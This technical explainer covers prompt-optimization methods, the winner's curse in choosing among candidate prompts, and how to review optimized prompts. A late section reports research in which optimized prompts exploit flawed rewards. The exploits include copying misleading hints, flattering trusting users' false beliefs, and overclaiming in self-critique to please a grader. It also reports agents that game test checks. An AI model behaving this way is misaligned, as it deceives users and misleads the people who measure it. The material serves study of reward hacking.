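TextReg beats TextGrad by 7 points. Shorter text explains only part of that gain, since penalizing length alone gained 2.3 points. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's, averaging 131 tokens against 160, but did worse. Extra computation explains more of the gain. TextGrad gained 4.7 points when it wrote eight versions of each revision and a model picked the best, which took slightly more calls than TextReg.

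More general rules could plausibly explain the remaining 2.3 points, especially since accuracy fell when Fu and colleagues removed the filter on corrections. But they didn't measure how general the finished rules were, so the evidence is indirect.

On the original three-object puzzles, though, TextReg improved the prompt less than TextGrad did. The seed prompt averaged 87.8% on their test questions, TextGrad's prompt 91.0% and TextReg's 88.8%, so TextReg achieved less than a third of TextGrad's improvement. These differences are uncertain, with 100 test questions per puzzle, but a shop whose messages will stay much the same might reasonably prefer TextGrad's prompt.

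### Instructions or worked examples

Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts built on worked examples generalized better than optimized instructions, even though worked examples would seem to carry the greater risk of memorization because each contains an actual input and its answer. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison by measuring how far each optimizer's test scores fell short of its best selection scores. This time, GEPA's instructions had a smaller gap than MIPROv2's prompts, which combine instructions with worked examples. They attribute this to newer models being better at following instructions and at analysing their own failures.

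The test scores suggest that GEPA's smaller gap could instead come from its way of searching. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks by 12.2 points, and MIPROv2 raised it by 5.6. When MIPROv2 could change only the instructions, its gain fell to 4.1 points, so worked examples helped slightly on average within the same optimizer. The effect varied a lot by task. On HotpotQA, MIPROv2 scored 58% with worked examples and 38% without them, while on PUPA it scored 83.4% with them and 91.9% without.

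Prompt length is a clearer reason to prefer instructions. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, and the owner pays for a prompt's tokens on every call.

### Which revisions help

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at individual revisions instead of finished prompts. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs and recorded how accuracy changed from one prompt to the next. Some kinds of revision are more common at certain stages of a search or with certain models, so they weighted the pairs to make those with and without a given feature comparable. Four associations survived their correction for testing many combinations:

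| What the revision added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The weighting can't rule out every other explanation. Optimizers tend to add reminders after a prompt has failed, so a reminder may be a sign that the search was going badly rather than the cause of the loss. The maths result also depends heavily on MultiArith, where the difference before weighting was −27.7 points. On GSM8K, which contributed only 14 revisions with reminders, it was −1.9.

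Gong and Wen checked their GPT-4o ratings against simple text statistics. They treat word count as support for the finding on redundant information, but longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points in sequential tasks and a loss of 6.0 points in questions that require several facts. These results are exploratory, but they give no reason to think that adding text is always harmful.

### Do optimizers learn from the examples at all?

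An optimizer can memorize particular examples only if it takes information from them. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each model parameter to reduce error. TextGrad and similar optimizers treat written criticism as a "textual gradient" that guides changes to a prompt in the same way. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this analogy by giving the optimizer wrong answers, which should mislead it if the analogy holds.

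The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each prompt search used 30 training questions, three at a time. Supplying wrong answers to those questions caused no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out caused a significant drop only on the lying puzzles. The main comparisons used 30 searches per setting and had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed.

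The optimizer learned something from the examples. Criticizing actual outputs led to better prompts than simply asking for better wording, on both the lying puzzles and the arithmetic. Melcer and colleagues think this criticism mostly teaches format and general approach, such as reasoning step by step or not concluding "unknown", and seldom anything specific to one question. If so, memorization is less common than the kettle rule suggests, at least in short searches like these.

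Careless labels can still harm a prompt when their errors follow a pattern. The wrong answers in this experiment were mostly arbitrary, so no simple rule could have fitted them. But in Wahi's compliance suite, the faulty tax labels erred in a consistent direction, and the optimizer deleted useful rules to match them.

### Limits on each round

The simplest precaution is a strict gate, which rejects any revision that lowers the selection score. When Fu and colleagues applied one to searches on school maths problems, each method accepted at most three of its 12 revisions. They considered this too restrictive and ran their main experiments with a gate that tolerated a drop of one percentage point. But the prompts from the strict gate did better on two other sets of arithmetic problems, so most of the rejected revisions apparently didn't help on these tasks. TextGrad averaged 91.6% with the strict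 gate and 88.9% with the tolerant one, and the other two methods also did slightly better with the strict gate.

Melcer and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing revisions by their selection scores. But they ran only five searches per setting with selection, so each comparison had an 18% chance of detecting even a large benefit.

A cap on edits, like SkillOpt's limit of four at a time, restricts how much text a bad round can add. It doesn't distinguish between a general rule and the kettle rule, since each is one sentence. It can also block an improvement that needs several changes at once, such as a new output format and the rules that depend on it. The exact limit may not matter much. When Fu and colleagues varied TextReg's growth threshold for advising shortening between 5% and 50%, accuracy on the seven-object puzzles changed by at most 2.5 points.

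Larger feedback batches make it easier to tell a pattern from a single case. GEPA, TextReg and the experiments with wrong answers all used batches of three. If one cause accounts for 20% of failures, it appears at least twice in only 10% of random batches of three failures, but in 62% of batches of ten. However, larger batches allow fewer revisions from the same number of examples, and the model may overlook a rare but real problem. TextReg's RuleBank instead counts corrections across small batches, and 79% of the accepted rules matched one already on the list.

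*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds successes to the batch. Its optimizer, GRACE, shows the model three failures and three successes so that it can correct the failures without breaking whatever produced the successes.

Early stopping ends the search before narrow rules pile up. Fu and colleagues tested the intermediate prompts on seven-object puzzles with two models:

| Method | Seed | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 9 | Step 12 |
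|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 42.0% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 42.0% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.0% |

None of the three improved after step 9, and most of the gain came by step 3. Shi and colleagues report the same pattern for optimizers that revise prompts from failures, with most of the improvement on a question-classification task coming in the first two or three steps. Stopping that early can still miss later gains. In the series of PUPA prompts that Agrawal and colleagues print, the first revision raised the score from 82.3 to 91.0, and two later ones raised it to 94.7.

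These searches did not use the seven-object puzzles, so an owner would not have seen the drop at step 12. The practical rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds without a better selection score, but the search may not stop where the prompt works best on other kinds of input.

After five rejected revisions in a row, GRACE has a model merge redundant passages and replace specific instructions with broader ones, then continues the search from the shorter prompt. On five reasoning tasks, GRACE averaged 94.1%, compared with 89.4% for the best of four other methods, and it needed fewer than 80 prompts, while the others had about 300. GRACE's scores reflect its mixed batches and strict gate as well as the compression. For every method, Shi and colleagues tested several of the top prompts and reported the best test result, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

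In TextReg's more direct test, removing the step that shortens and generalizes the prompt after each rewrite raised average accuracy on the three-object puzzles from 88.8% to 90.1% but lowered it on the harder ones. An owner can compress the winning prompt once, score both versions on the selection set, and keep the shorter one if the difference is within noise.

However, selection scores are a poor way to judge rules that rarely apply. A customer may report a smell of gas from a heater only once a year, so a rule for that message would look as narrow as the kettle rule and add nothing to the score. The shop should keep such rules in a part of the prompt that the optimizer can't edit.

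## Choosing among candidate prompts on noisy scores

Because of the winner's curse, the selection score of an optimizer's chosen prompt is too high on average, even if the metric is perfect and nothing has leaked. This error can be estimated from the number of selection examples, the number of candidates, and how often the prompts get different results.

### From one comparison to the best of sixteen

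With q again as the share of examples on which a candidate and the seed disagree, and δ as the true gain, the gain measured on n selection examples has a standard error of

√( (q − δ²) / n )

Suppose the candidate is no better than the seed, and only one of the two prompts is correct on 16% of examples. With 50 examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 points.

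This error averages out for a single candidate but not for the highest-scoring of several. The table gives the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, along with √(2 ln K), a common approximation that is accurate only when K is very large.

| Candidates (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
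| √(2 ln K) | 0 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.67 | 2.10 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 3.03 |

Suppose 16 candidate prompts are all exactly as good as the seed prompt, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The highest-scoring candidate will then appear, on average, about 10 points better than the seed (1.77 × 5.7).

But the errors are not independent, because all 16 candidates are compared with the same seed on the same examples. If the seed was unlucky on those 50, every candidate looks better than it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write this as

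measured gain = true gain + c + η

where c is the error that all candidates share and η is each candidate's own error. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it can't make one candidate stand out, and it averages to zero over many selection sets. Only η feeds the maximum. Its variance is easy to estimate, because c cancels when two candidates are compared with each other, which leaves twice the variance of η.

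In Hu and Tang's runs, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance was specific to individual candidates. If that share is half, the relevant standard error falls from 5.7 to 4.0 points, and the best of the 16 candidates appears 1.77 × 4.0 = 7 points better than the seed. With 500 examples, this apparent gain shrinks to 2.2 points. Going from 16 to 100 candidates without adding examples raises it from 7 points to only 10.

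In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation s and the errors specific to each candidate have a standard deviation e, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²). With s at 3 points and e at 4, the best of 16 leads the average by 8.8 points, of which 3.2 are real.

The rule that a candidate must beat the current prompt adds its own bias when most candidates are harmful. If a revision is actually 4 points worse than the current prompt, and the difference is measured with a standard error of 4 points, the revision will still score higher 16% of the time. In those cases it will be accepted and recorded as an improvement, with an average apparent gain of 2 points.

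*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that gives a valid range for the winner's true score. However the candidates' errors depend on one another, the correction widens the usual confidence interval when several candidates have close scores and barely changes it when one is far ahead. The method assumes a fixed list of candidates, so it suits a search that generates all its prompts in advance better than one that generates new prompts after scoring earlier ones on the same examples.

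### What 600 held-out examples revealed

Hu and Tang tested how well this account fits actual searches. In their main experiments, small Qwen2.5 models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model read the current prompt and four of that prompt's failures, then wrote four revisions. The program kept the best revision if it scored higher than the current prompt on the selection set, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

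The tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Every search started from a one-sentence prompt, such as "Classify the question." For each task, 600 examples not used for feedback or selection gave the true accuracy to within about two points.

In preliminary runs, Hu and Tang scored every revision on the 600 examples. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first-round revisions improved on the one-sentence seed. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of revisions were better than the prompt they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and the average revision lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the revisions made little difference. When the winner was chosen using 16 examples, between 1% and 51% of its lead over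 the other revisions was real.

The main study repeated each setting eight times, with 20 rounds per run, and its hypotheses were written down before the first run. The table shows the final prompts under greedy acceptance.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 selection examples | Inflation, 16 examples | True gain, 256 examples | Inflation, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
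| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection examples and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Banking77 is also the worst case for an owner who reads only the selection scores, because with 16 examples these scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

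The formula gets the size of the effect about right on average. For revisions accepted in the first round, Hu and Tang combined it with estimates of the candidates' quality from earlier runs. It predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 examples and 3.8 with 64, and the observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. They made this comparison after the runs had finished, and the formula was several points off in individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 examples, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the observed value was 12.9.

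Because a one-sentence seed leaves easy improvements to find, Hu and Tang also ran the search on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 selection examples, the search's reported gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points, while true accuracy fell by 1.5. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the true gain was 0.2. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing the results of the other four, which weakens the significance tests but does little to explain such a wide gap between reported and true gains.

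### GEPA and MIPROv2 under the same test

Researchers can test a full prompt optimizer on the same held-out examples. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the task and Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. They compared the GEPA runs after 2,250 scored examples.

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 examples | True gain, 16 examples | Reported gain, 256 examples | True gain, 256 examples |
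|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 examples, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was 6.6 points, on Banking77. With so few runs, that was not significantly different from the 2.4 points with 256 examples. These results do not undermine the gains that the GEPA paper reports, which were measured on separate test sets.

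GEPA's overstatement on TREC was also nearly twice the 14 points the formula predicts for a pool of that size. The formula applies to a batch of candidates scored once, whereas GEPA's candidates gradually adapt to the selection set.

Despite such misleading scores, the small set did not measurably reduce GEPA's true accuracy. Because each candidate was scored on 16 examples instead of 256, GEPA could try 91 candidates instead of 9 on the same budget, and the wider search made up for the worse choices. MIPROv2 tried the same number of combinations with either set. Its true gain on TREC doubled with 256 examples, but this required 16 times as much evaluation. With only 16 examples, many prompts get the same score. In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with the small set, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the seed.

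### Lock-in

Most optimizers reuse one selection set for the whole search, so a prompt that gets a lucky score keeps that advantage over every later candidate. Suppose the shop's current prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 80% on the selection set. The optimizer will reject a new candidate that scores 75%, even if its true accuracy is also 75%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would block harmful candidates as well as good ones, and it is weaker when a revision inherits some of its parent's luck along with most of its text.

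Several of their results are consistent with this explanation. With 16 selection examples, average inflation rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the second half of the search. When a revision replaced an already selected prompt, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points given by the formula for fresh examples. This smaller error would be expected if the revision had to beat a score that was already inflated by luck.

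It is harder to tell whether lock-in makes the optimizer miss useful improvements. In the preliminary runs, the share of revisions that looked better on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half. The share that was truly better fell only from 50% to 16%, so the optimizer seems to have missed many improvements. But nearly all of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the error of a measurement on 600 examples. The share of revisions that gained more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as fast as the share that looked better, so there may have been almost no larger improvements left to find.

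The direct test is to draw new selection examples in every round, so that lucky scores don't carry over. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, the 1.5B model on TREC with 64 examples. Over three runs, the searches with new examples accepted more revisions than the searches that reused theirs (33 against 16) but had a smaller true gain (14.4 points against 21.3). So the hidden threshold may do more good than harm when most revisions are bad. Three runs are too few to establish that, and the searches with new examples also had fewer usable candidates in each round. The study doesn't show that lock-in causes any of these patterns, or how large its net effect is.

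### Could luck explain the gain?

For each of their searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much the best candidate would typically seem to gain if no candidate were better than the seed. They took the differences between the winner's and the seed's scores on each example, shifted them to average zero, and gave them random signs to simulate a candidate. They simulated as many candidates as the search had scored, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times.

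| Search | Candidates and selection examples | Gain in selection | Typical gain from luck | Gain that luck exceeds 5% of the time | Gain in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 on 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 on 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 on 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 on 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |

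The GEPA rows are in points of the weighted composite score, and the SkillOpt rows use F1 and exact match. Both searches on MATH-500 had a reported gain of 6.0 points. GEPA scored three candidates on 100 examples, so luck was an unlikely explanation, and most of the gain remained on the test, although much of it came from answer format. SkillOpt scored 20 candidates on 50 examples, where luck alone would produce a gain of about 6.0 points, and almost none of the gain remained on the test.

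Giummarra and colleagues also estimate the effect of luck with the √(2 ln K) shortcut, which overstates it when there are few candidates. For GEPA's three candidates on MATH-500, the shortcut gives 3.4 points, while the simulation gives 1.9 and the exact expected maximum is 2.0. Using the shortcut as a cut-off would therefore reject some real improvements.

The simulation can also overstate the gain from luck because it gives every candidate independent errors. If half of the noise is shared, as in Hu and Tang's runs, the typical gain from luck in the last row falls from 6.2 to about 4.4 points. But the simulation also ignores that optimizers write new candidates in response to earlier scores, which could make luck more important. Giummarra and colleagues treat the result as a warning sign, not as a test that a prompt can pass.

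Their SkillOpt search on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B shows why. Its one accepted edit raised the selection score by 15.6 points, much more than chance produced in the comparable DeepSeek search, but lowered the test score by 3.2 points. However, the seed scored 0.620 on the selection examples while the baseline prompt scored 0.82 on the test, a gap too large to explain by random sampling of 100 questions. SkillOpt's program may have presented or scored the questions differently from the final test, in which case the edit could have fixed a problem that didn't exist in the test.

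Each of these results comes from a single search. An earlier run of the same Qwen experiment produced a different skill file, which lost only 0.3 points on HotpotQA.

### Stricter rules for accepting a candidate

A stricter rule than greedy acceptance should let through fewer candidates that were merely lucky. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the examples that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, each of these examples is like a coin toss. The rule accepts the candidate only if coin tosses would produce at least as many wins less than 5% of the time. This requires at least five wins, even with no losses, which is an apparent gain of 31 points on a selection set of 16 examples.

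*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns the same comparison into a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate at each disagreement, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the program checks after every example and stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, which is why such tests are called anytime-valid.

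Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. Small gains take many more examples. Suppose two prompts disagree on 15% of examples and the candidate is 5 points better, so it wins about 10 of every 100 examples and loses about 5. After 100 examples, the stake is typically 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5⁵ = 1.8, and it takes about 500 examples to reach 20. If the candidate is instead 10 points better, about 90 examples are enough.

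ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 examples for selection and 120 others to check every accepted revision. In one experiment on GSM8K, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so each search had one large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement. PACE made only one change, the one that brought the large improvement, and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

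In another experiment, there was no improvement to find, and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE made almost none. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest ended where it began, so most of its accepted changes were pointless rather than harmful.

An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of examples did about as well as PACE in these experiments, so the results support strict tests in general more than the betting scheme. Strict tests can also miss part of an improvement, as ZayxShawn notes. When the available improvement was a milder 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it and PACE captured 14 points. The 1-in-20 limit also applies to each candidate, not to the whole search, and it assumes that the candidate was not first picked as the best of several on the same examples.

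Select-then-confirm avoids that last problem by splitting the selection set. The candidate that scores best on one half must then beat the current prompt on the other half, though scores on each half are noisier than scores on the full set.

Bayesian shrinkage starts from what earlier searches have shown about revisions of this kind. If the average revision has a true effect μ, the effects have a standard deviation s, and each measured gain has an independent error with standard deviation e, the expected improvement is positive only when the measured gain exceeds

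−μe² / s²

In Hu and Tang's earlier runs with the 1.5B model on TREC, later revisions had a mean effect of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise variance is 0.1 per example, a revision must score 12 points higher than the current prompt on 16 examples to be worth accepting, but only 0.7 points higher on 256. Greedy acceptance always uses a threshold of zero. Hu and Tang's version also allows for the shared error and never accepts a candidate that scores lower than the current prompt.

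*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to choose among about ten candidate prompts scored on 30 selection examples. The program draws 30 examples from this set with replacement, notes which candidate scores best on them, and repeats this 20 times. It returns the candidate that wins most often, choosing the shorter one if two tie.

Resampling can show that a lead rests on one or two examples, but not that a candidate merely happens to suit the original 30, because such a candidate will also suit most samples drawn from them. The paper's error bound shrinks as the number of resamples grows, even though resamples add no new evidence. This happens only because the proof assumes that the truly best candidate wins more than half of the resamples, which is what is in doubt.

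With two candidates, the method nearly always picks the same one as greedy selection. It can do worse than greedy selection with ten, because three near-copies of the best prompt may split their wins so that a weaker prompt is chosen. ESPO as a whole beat GEPA by an average of 3.8 points over seven benchmarks, starting from deliberately bad prompts, but it also diagnoses errors and writes candidates differently. The direct evidence for the resampling step is that accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Liu and colleagues varied the candidates more without it. They used 500 test examples, which gives a score a margin of error of 3.8 points.

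### One decision compared with a whole search

Hu and Tang compared most of these rules, first on isolated decisions and then in complete searches. For the isolated decisions, they drew new selection examples each time and measured the average change in true accuracy per decision. The complete searches reused 16 examples.

| Rule | One decision, 16 examples | One decision, 128 examples | Whole search with 16 examples, compared with greedy |
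|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 | |
| McNemar, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 | about −5 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 | not tested |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 | −1.6 |
| Bayesian, from earlier runs | +0.28 | +0.66 | −2.1 |

In isolated decisions with 16 examples, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy on average. All the other rules avoided this loss, mainly by accepting fewer candidates. The greedy rule accepted a candidate in 44% of decisions and the Bayesian rule in 8%, but more than half of the candidates each rule accepted were harmful.

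None of the tested rules came out ahead over whole searches. The Bayesian rule and select-then-confirm did worse, possibly by chance, but the margins of error are consistent with a benefit of at most about one point.

The most likely reason is that a long search can recover from accepting a harmful revision by finding a better one in a later round, but it loses a good revision that it rejects unless the model happens to write something similar again. On TREC, the first good rewrite of a one-sentence seed improves accuracy a great deal, and McNemar's test usually rejected it. In eight searches with the 7B model, the test accepted only one revision in total and ended 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance. On Banking77, where few revisions helped, the test accepted none, so it reported no false progress and lost no accuracy.

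Lock-in may be another reason. If a prompt with a lucky score already makes greedy acceptance stricter as the search goes on, an extra threshold adds little protection and blocks more of the remaining good revisions. This effect could not appear in the isolated decisions, which used new examples each time.

The Bayesian rule also depends on how well earlier runs predict the current one. It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single earlier run and it finished 5.7 points behind greedy acceptance. Most prompt owners would have no such run, since it requires scoring every revision on hundreds of extra examples.

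Shrinkage is more useful for correcting the reported gain than for choosing the prompt. Hu and Tang used each search's own scores to estimate how much of every accepted lead was real, then reduced the reported gains to match. With 16 selection examples, this cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7 without further model calls. In particular settings, the corrected gain was still wrong by up to 8.5 points, because the scores don't reflect the error that all candidates share. Only examples that the search has never used can reveal that error, but even 64 of them help.

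### When a larger selection set pays

With greedy acceptance, increasing the number of selection examples from 16 to 256 raised true accuracy on TREC by 10.5 points for the 1.5B model and 6.4 points for the 7B model. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which is within the noise.

The difference probably arose because there were more improvements to find on TREC than on GSM8K. On TREC, the 1.5B model answered only about 10% of the questions correctly with the seed prompt, and some revisions were far better than others. More precise scores let the search detect successive improvements, and it accepted 46 revisions over eight runs instead of 22. On GSM8K, no rule gained more than 3.1 points with any size of selection set, and a precise score can't identify better prompts when the pool contains hardly any. The maths scores were also unstable, since rerunning the same seed prompt under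 a different server load changed up to 9.8% of the answers.

Even on TREC, the benefit depends on the model. When Qwen3.5-4B started from the one-sentence seed, it gained 37 to 39 points with every size of selection set, because almost all of the gain came from the first rewrite and was large enough to detect with 16 examples.

On a fixed budget, a search that tries more prompts therefore has to score each one less precisely. One compromise is to search with a small set and score the finalists on a separate one. If the shop had 16 equally good candidates that disagreed with each other on 15% of messages, the best scorer on 100 messages would appear 4.8 points better than it is. With five such finalists and 100 new messages, the best scorer would appear 3.2 points better than it is.

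## Reading the winning prompt before using it

Somebody at the shop can read the optimized prompt in ten minutes before using any test messages on it. A score adds up results on the examples in the set, so it can't show why the prompt did well on them or what it would do with a message unlike any of them. The four findings below are invented and come from a prompt for sorting the shop's messages.

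| What the reader finds | Why the score missed it |
|---|---|
| A worked example repeats a customer's message word for word | The prompt still does well on the other messages |
| "Name the queue first, because the checker reads only the first word" | Satisfying the checker is what the score measures |
| The shop's own instruction to flag gas smells has gone | None of the 300 messages mentions a gas smell |
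| "Messages that begin with 'Form B' are returns" | All 300 came through the old website, where Form B was the returns form |

The line about the checker may be harmless if the shop's software also reads only the first word. Text written for a grader is more worrying when it serves no other purpose, as with the preamble of favoured words in Wahi's compliance suites. The missing gas instruction is the easiest problem to overlook because a deleted line leaves no trace in the finished prompt. Wahi's optimizer also deleted correct tax rules, which a lawyer would probably have noticed by comparing the old and new versions.

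### Prompts that spell out the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested how reliably an optimized prompt gives away a loophole in its metric. They built three tasks whose reward, the score that the search tries to raise, deliberately favours bad behaviour:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns the reward by following the hint where there is one and answering correctly elsewhere.
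- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others are skeptical. The model earns the reward by agreeing with the trusting users.
- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE, and then criticizes its own chain. A grading model reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lose points and confidently claiming that every link is sound can gain them.

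Biddulph and Carroll ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning on each task. They checked whether GEPA's finished prompt described the exploit, and whether the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. At similar rates of exploitation, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning did on all three tasks. They report that "a significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, but they don't give a percentage.

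One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to look up how the user usually treats advice. The model was to debunk the user's belief if the user consults professionals and checks facts, and to confirm it if the user acts on "blind trust". The models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share the user's belief, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and skeptical users differently.

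The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can exploit the reward without thinking about it first. They note that cheating on coding tasks usually shows up in the reasoning because it takes planning. Still, a prompt has a practical advantage for a reviewer because it is a single text that applies to every input, whereas reasoning appears one reply at a time and may not cover a rare case until a customer encounters it.

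In a step they call sanitization, they then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. This generally lowered the reward that GEPA had optimized, made exploitation less frequent, and raised the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted. The prompts evidently contained useful advice alongside the exploit. An owner who makes the same kind of edit should therefore expect the metric to fall, and that fall isn't a reason to restore the passage.

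Someone still needs to read the prompt after it has been sanitized. In one example, the shortened and sanitized sycophancy prompt contains instructions to cite the lack of scientific evidence and to make recommendations such as "Seek therapy". The reward for skeptical users included a criterion that the reply suggest talking to a human, so this recommendation probably comes from the metric too. Someone who knows the field should judge whether it suits every user with an odd belief.

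An exploit is also a reason to repair the metric, because the next search may find it again. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing the hints from the questions in Hinted MMLU and hiding the self-criticism from the grader in Word Chain.

### Exploits that a reader can miss

Sanitization sometimes removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still caused it, though less often than the full prompt. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a script that grades the answer. A prompt that began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the answer from these hints more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A worked example of the bad behaviour can also cause it, even without an explanation.

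Biddulph and Carroll expect that a careful person could spot such leftovers. That seems likely for the grading script, but a list of technical words looks suspicious mainly to someone who already knows the exploit. The researchers knew because they had designed the rewards, and each exploit was simple enough to describe in a sentence. A loophole that nobody planted may be harder to recognize. *PrefPO*, Distyl AI's page about its own optimizer, warns that prompts that exploit a metric can look reasonable and still change outputs in ways nobody requested.

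An optimizer also doesn't need to add an exploit to the prompt if the model already uses it. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism, even before optimization. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid before the model behaved well enough with the seed prompt for the experiment to work. A shop with this problem would find nothing wrong in the optimized prompt, so it should also read some of the outputs from the seed prompt.

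The seed prompt can also contain faults. Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective seed for school maths problems in *Reflection in the Dark*, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. A comparison with the seed highlights only the changed lines, so a fault in an unchanged line is easy to miss.

### What a model reviewer let through

In Wahi's system, the model reviewer reads only the edits that pass the coded checks. It grades them on whether they generalize, keep the prompt's structure, are concise and give instructions the agent can carry out. Across about fifty rounds over ten test suites, Wahi's field report counts 13 rejections and reversals by the coded checks and reruns.

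| Reason for rejection or reversal | Count | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | Running the examples again |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | Searching the text for known phrases |
| The edit added too many worked examples | 2 | Counting them |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 | Reading or parsing the prompt |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent can pass | 1 | An alarm on that case |

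The largest category is edits that the reviewer approved but a rerun showed to be faulty. Wahi's second paper concludes more generally that people can inspect prompts unusually well but must still test the behaviour afterwards.

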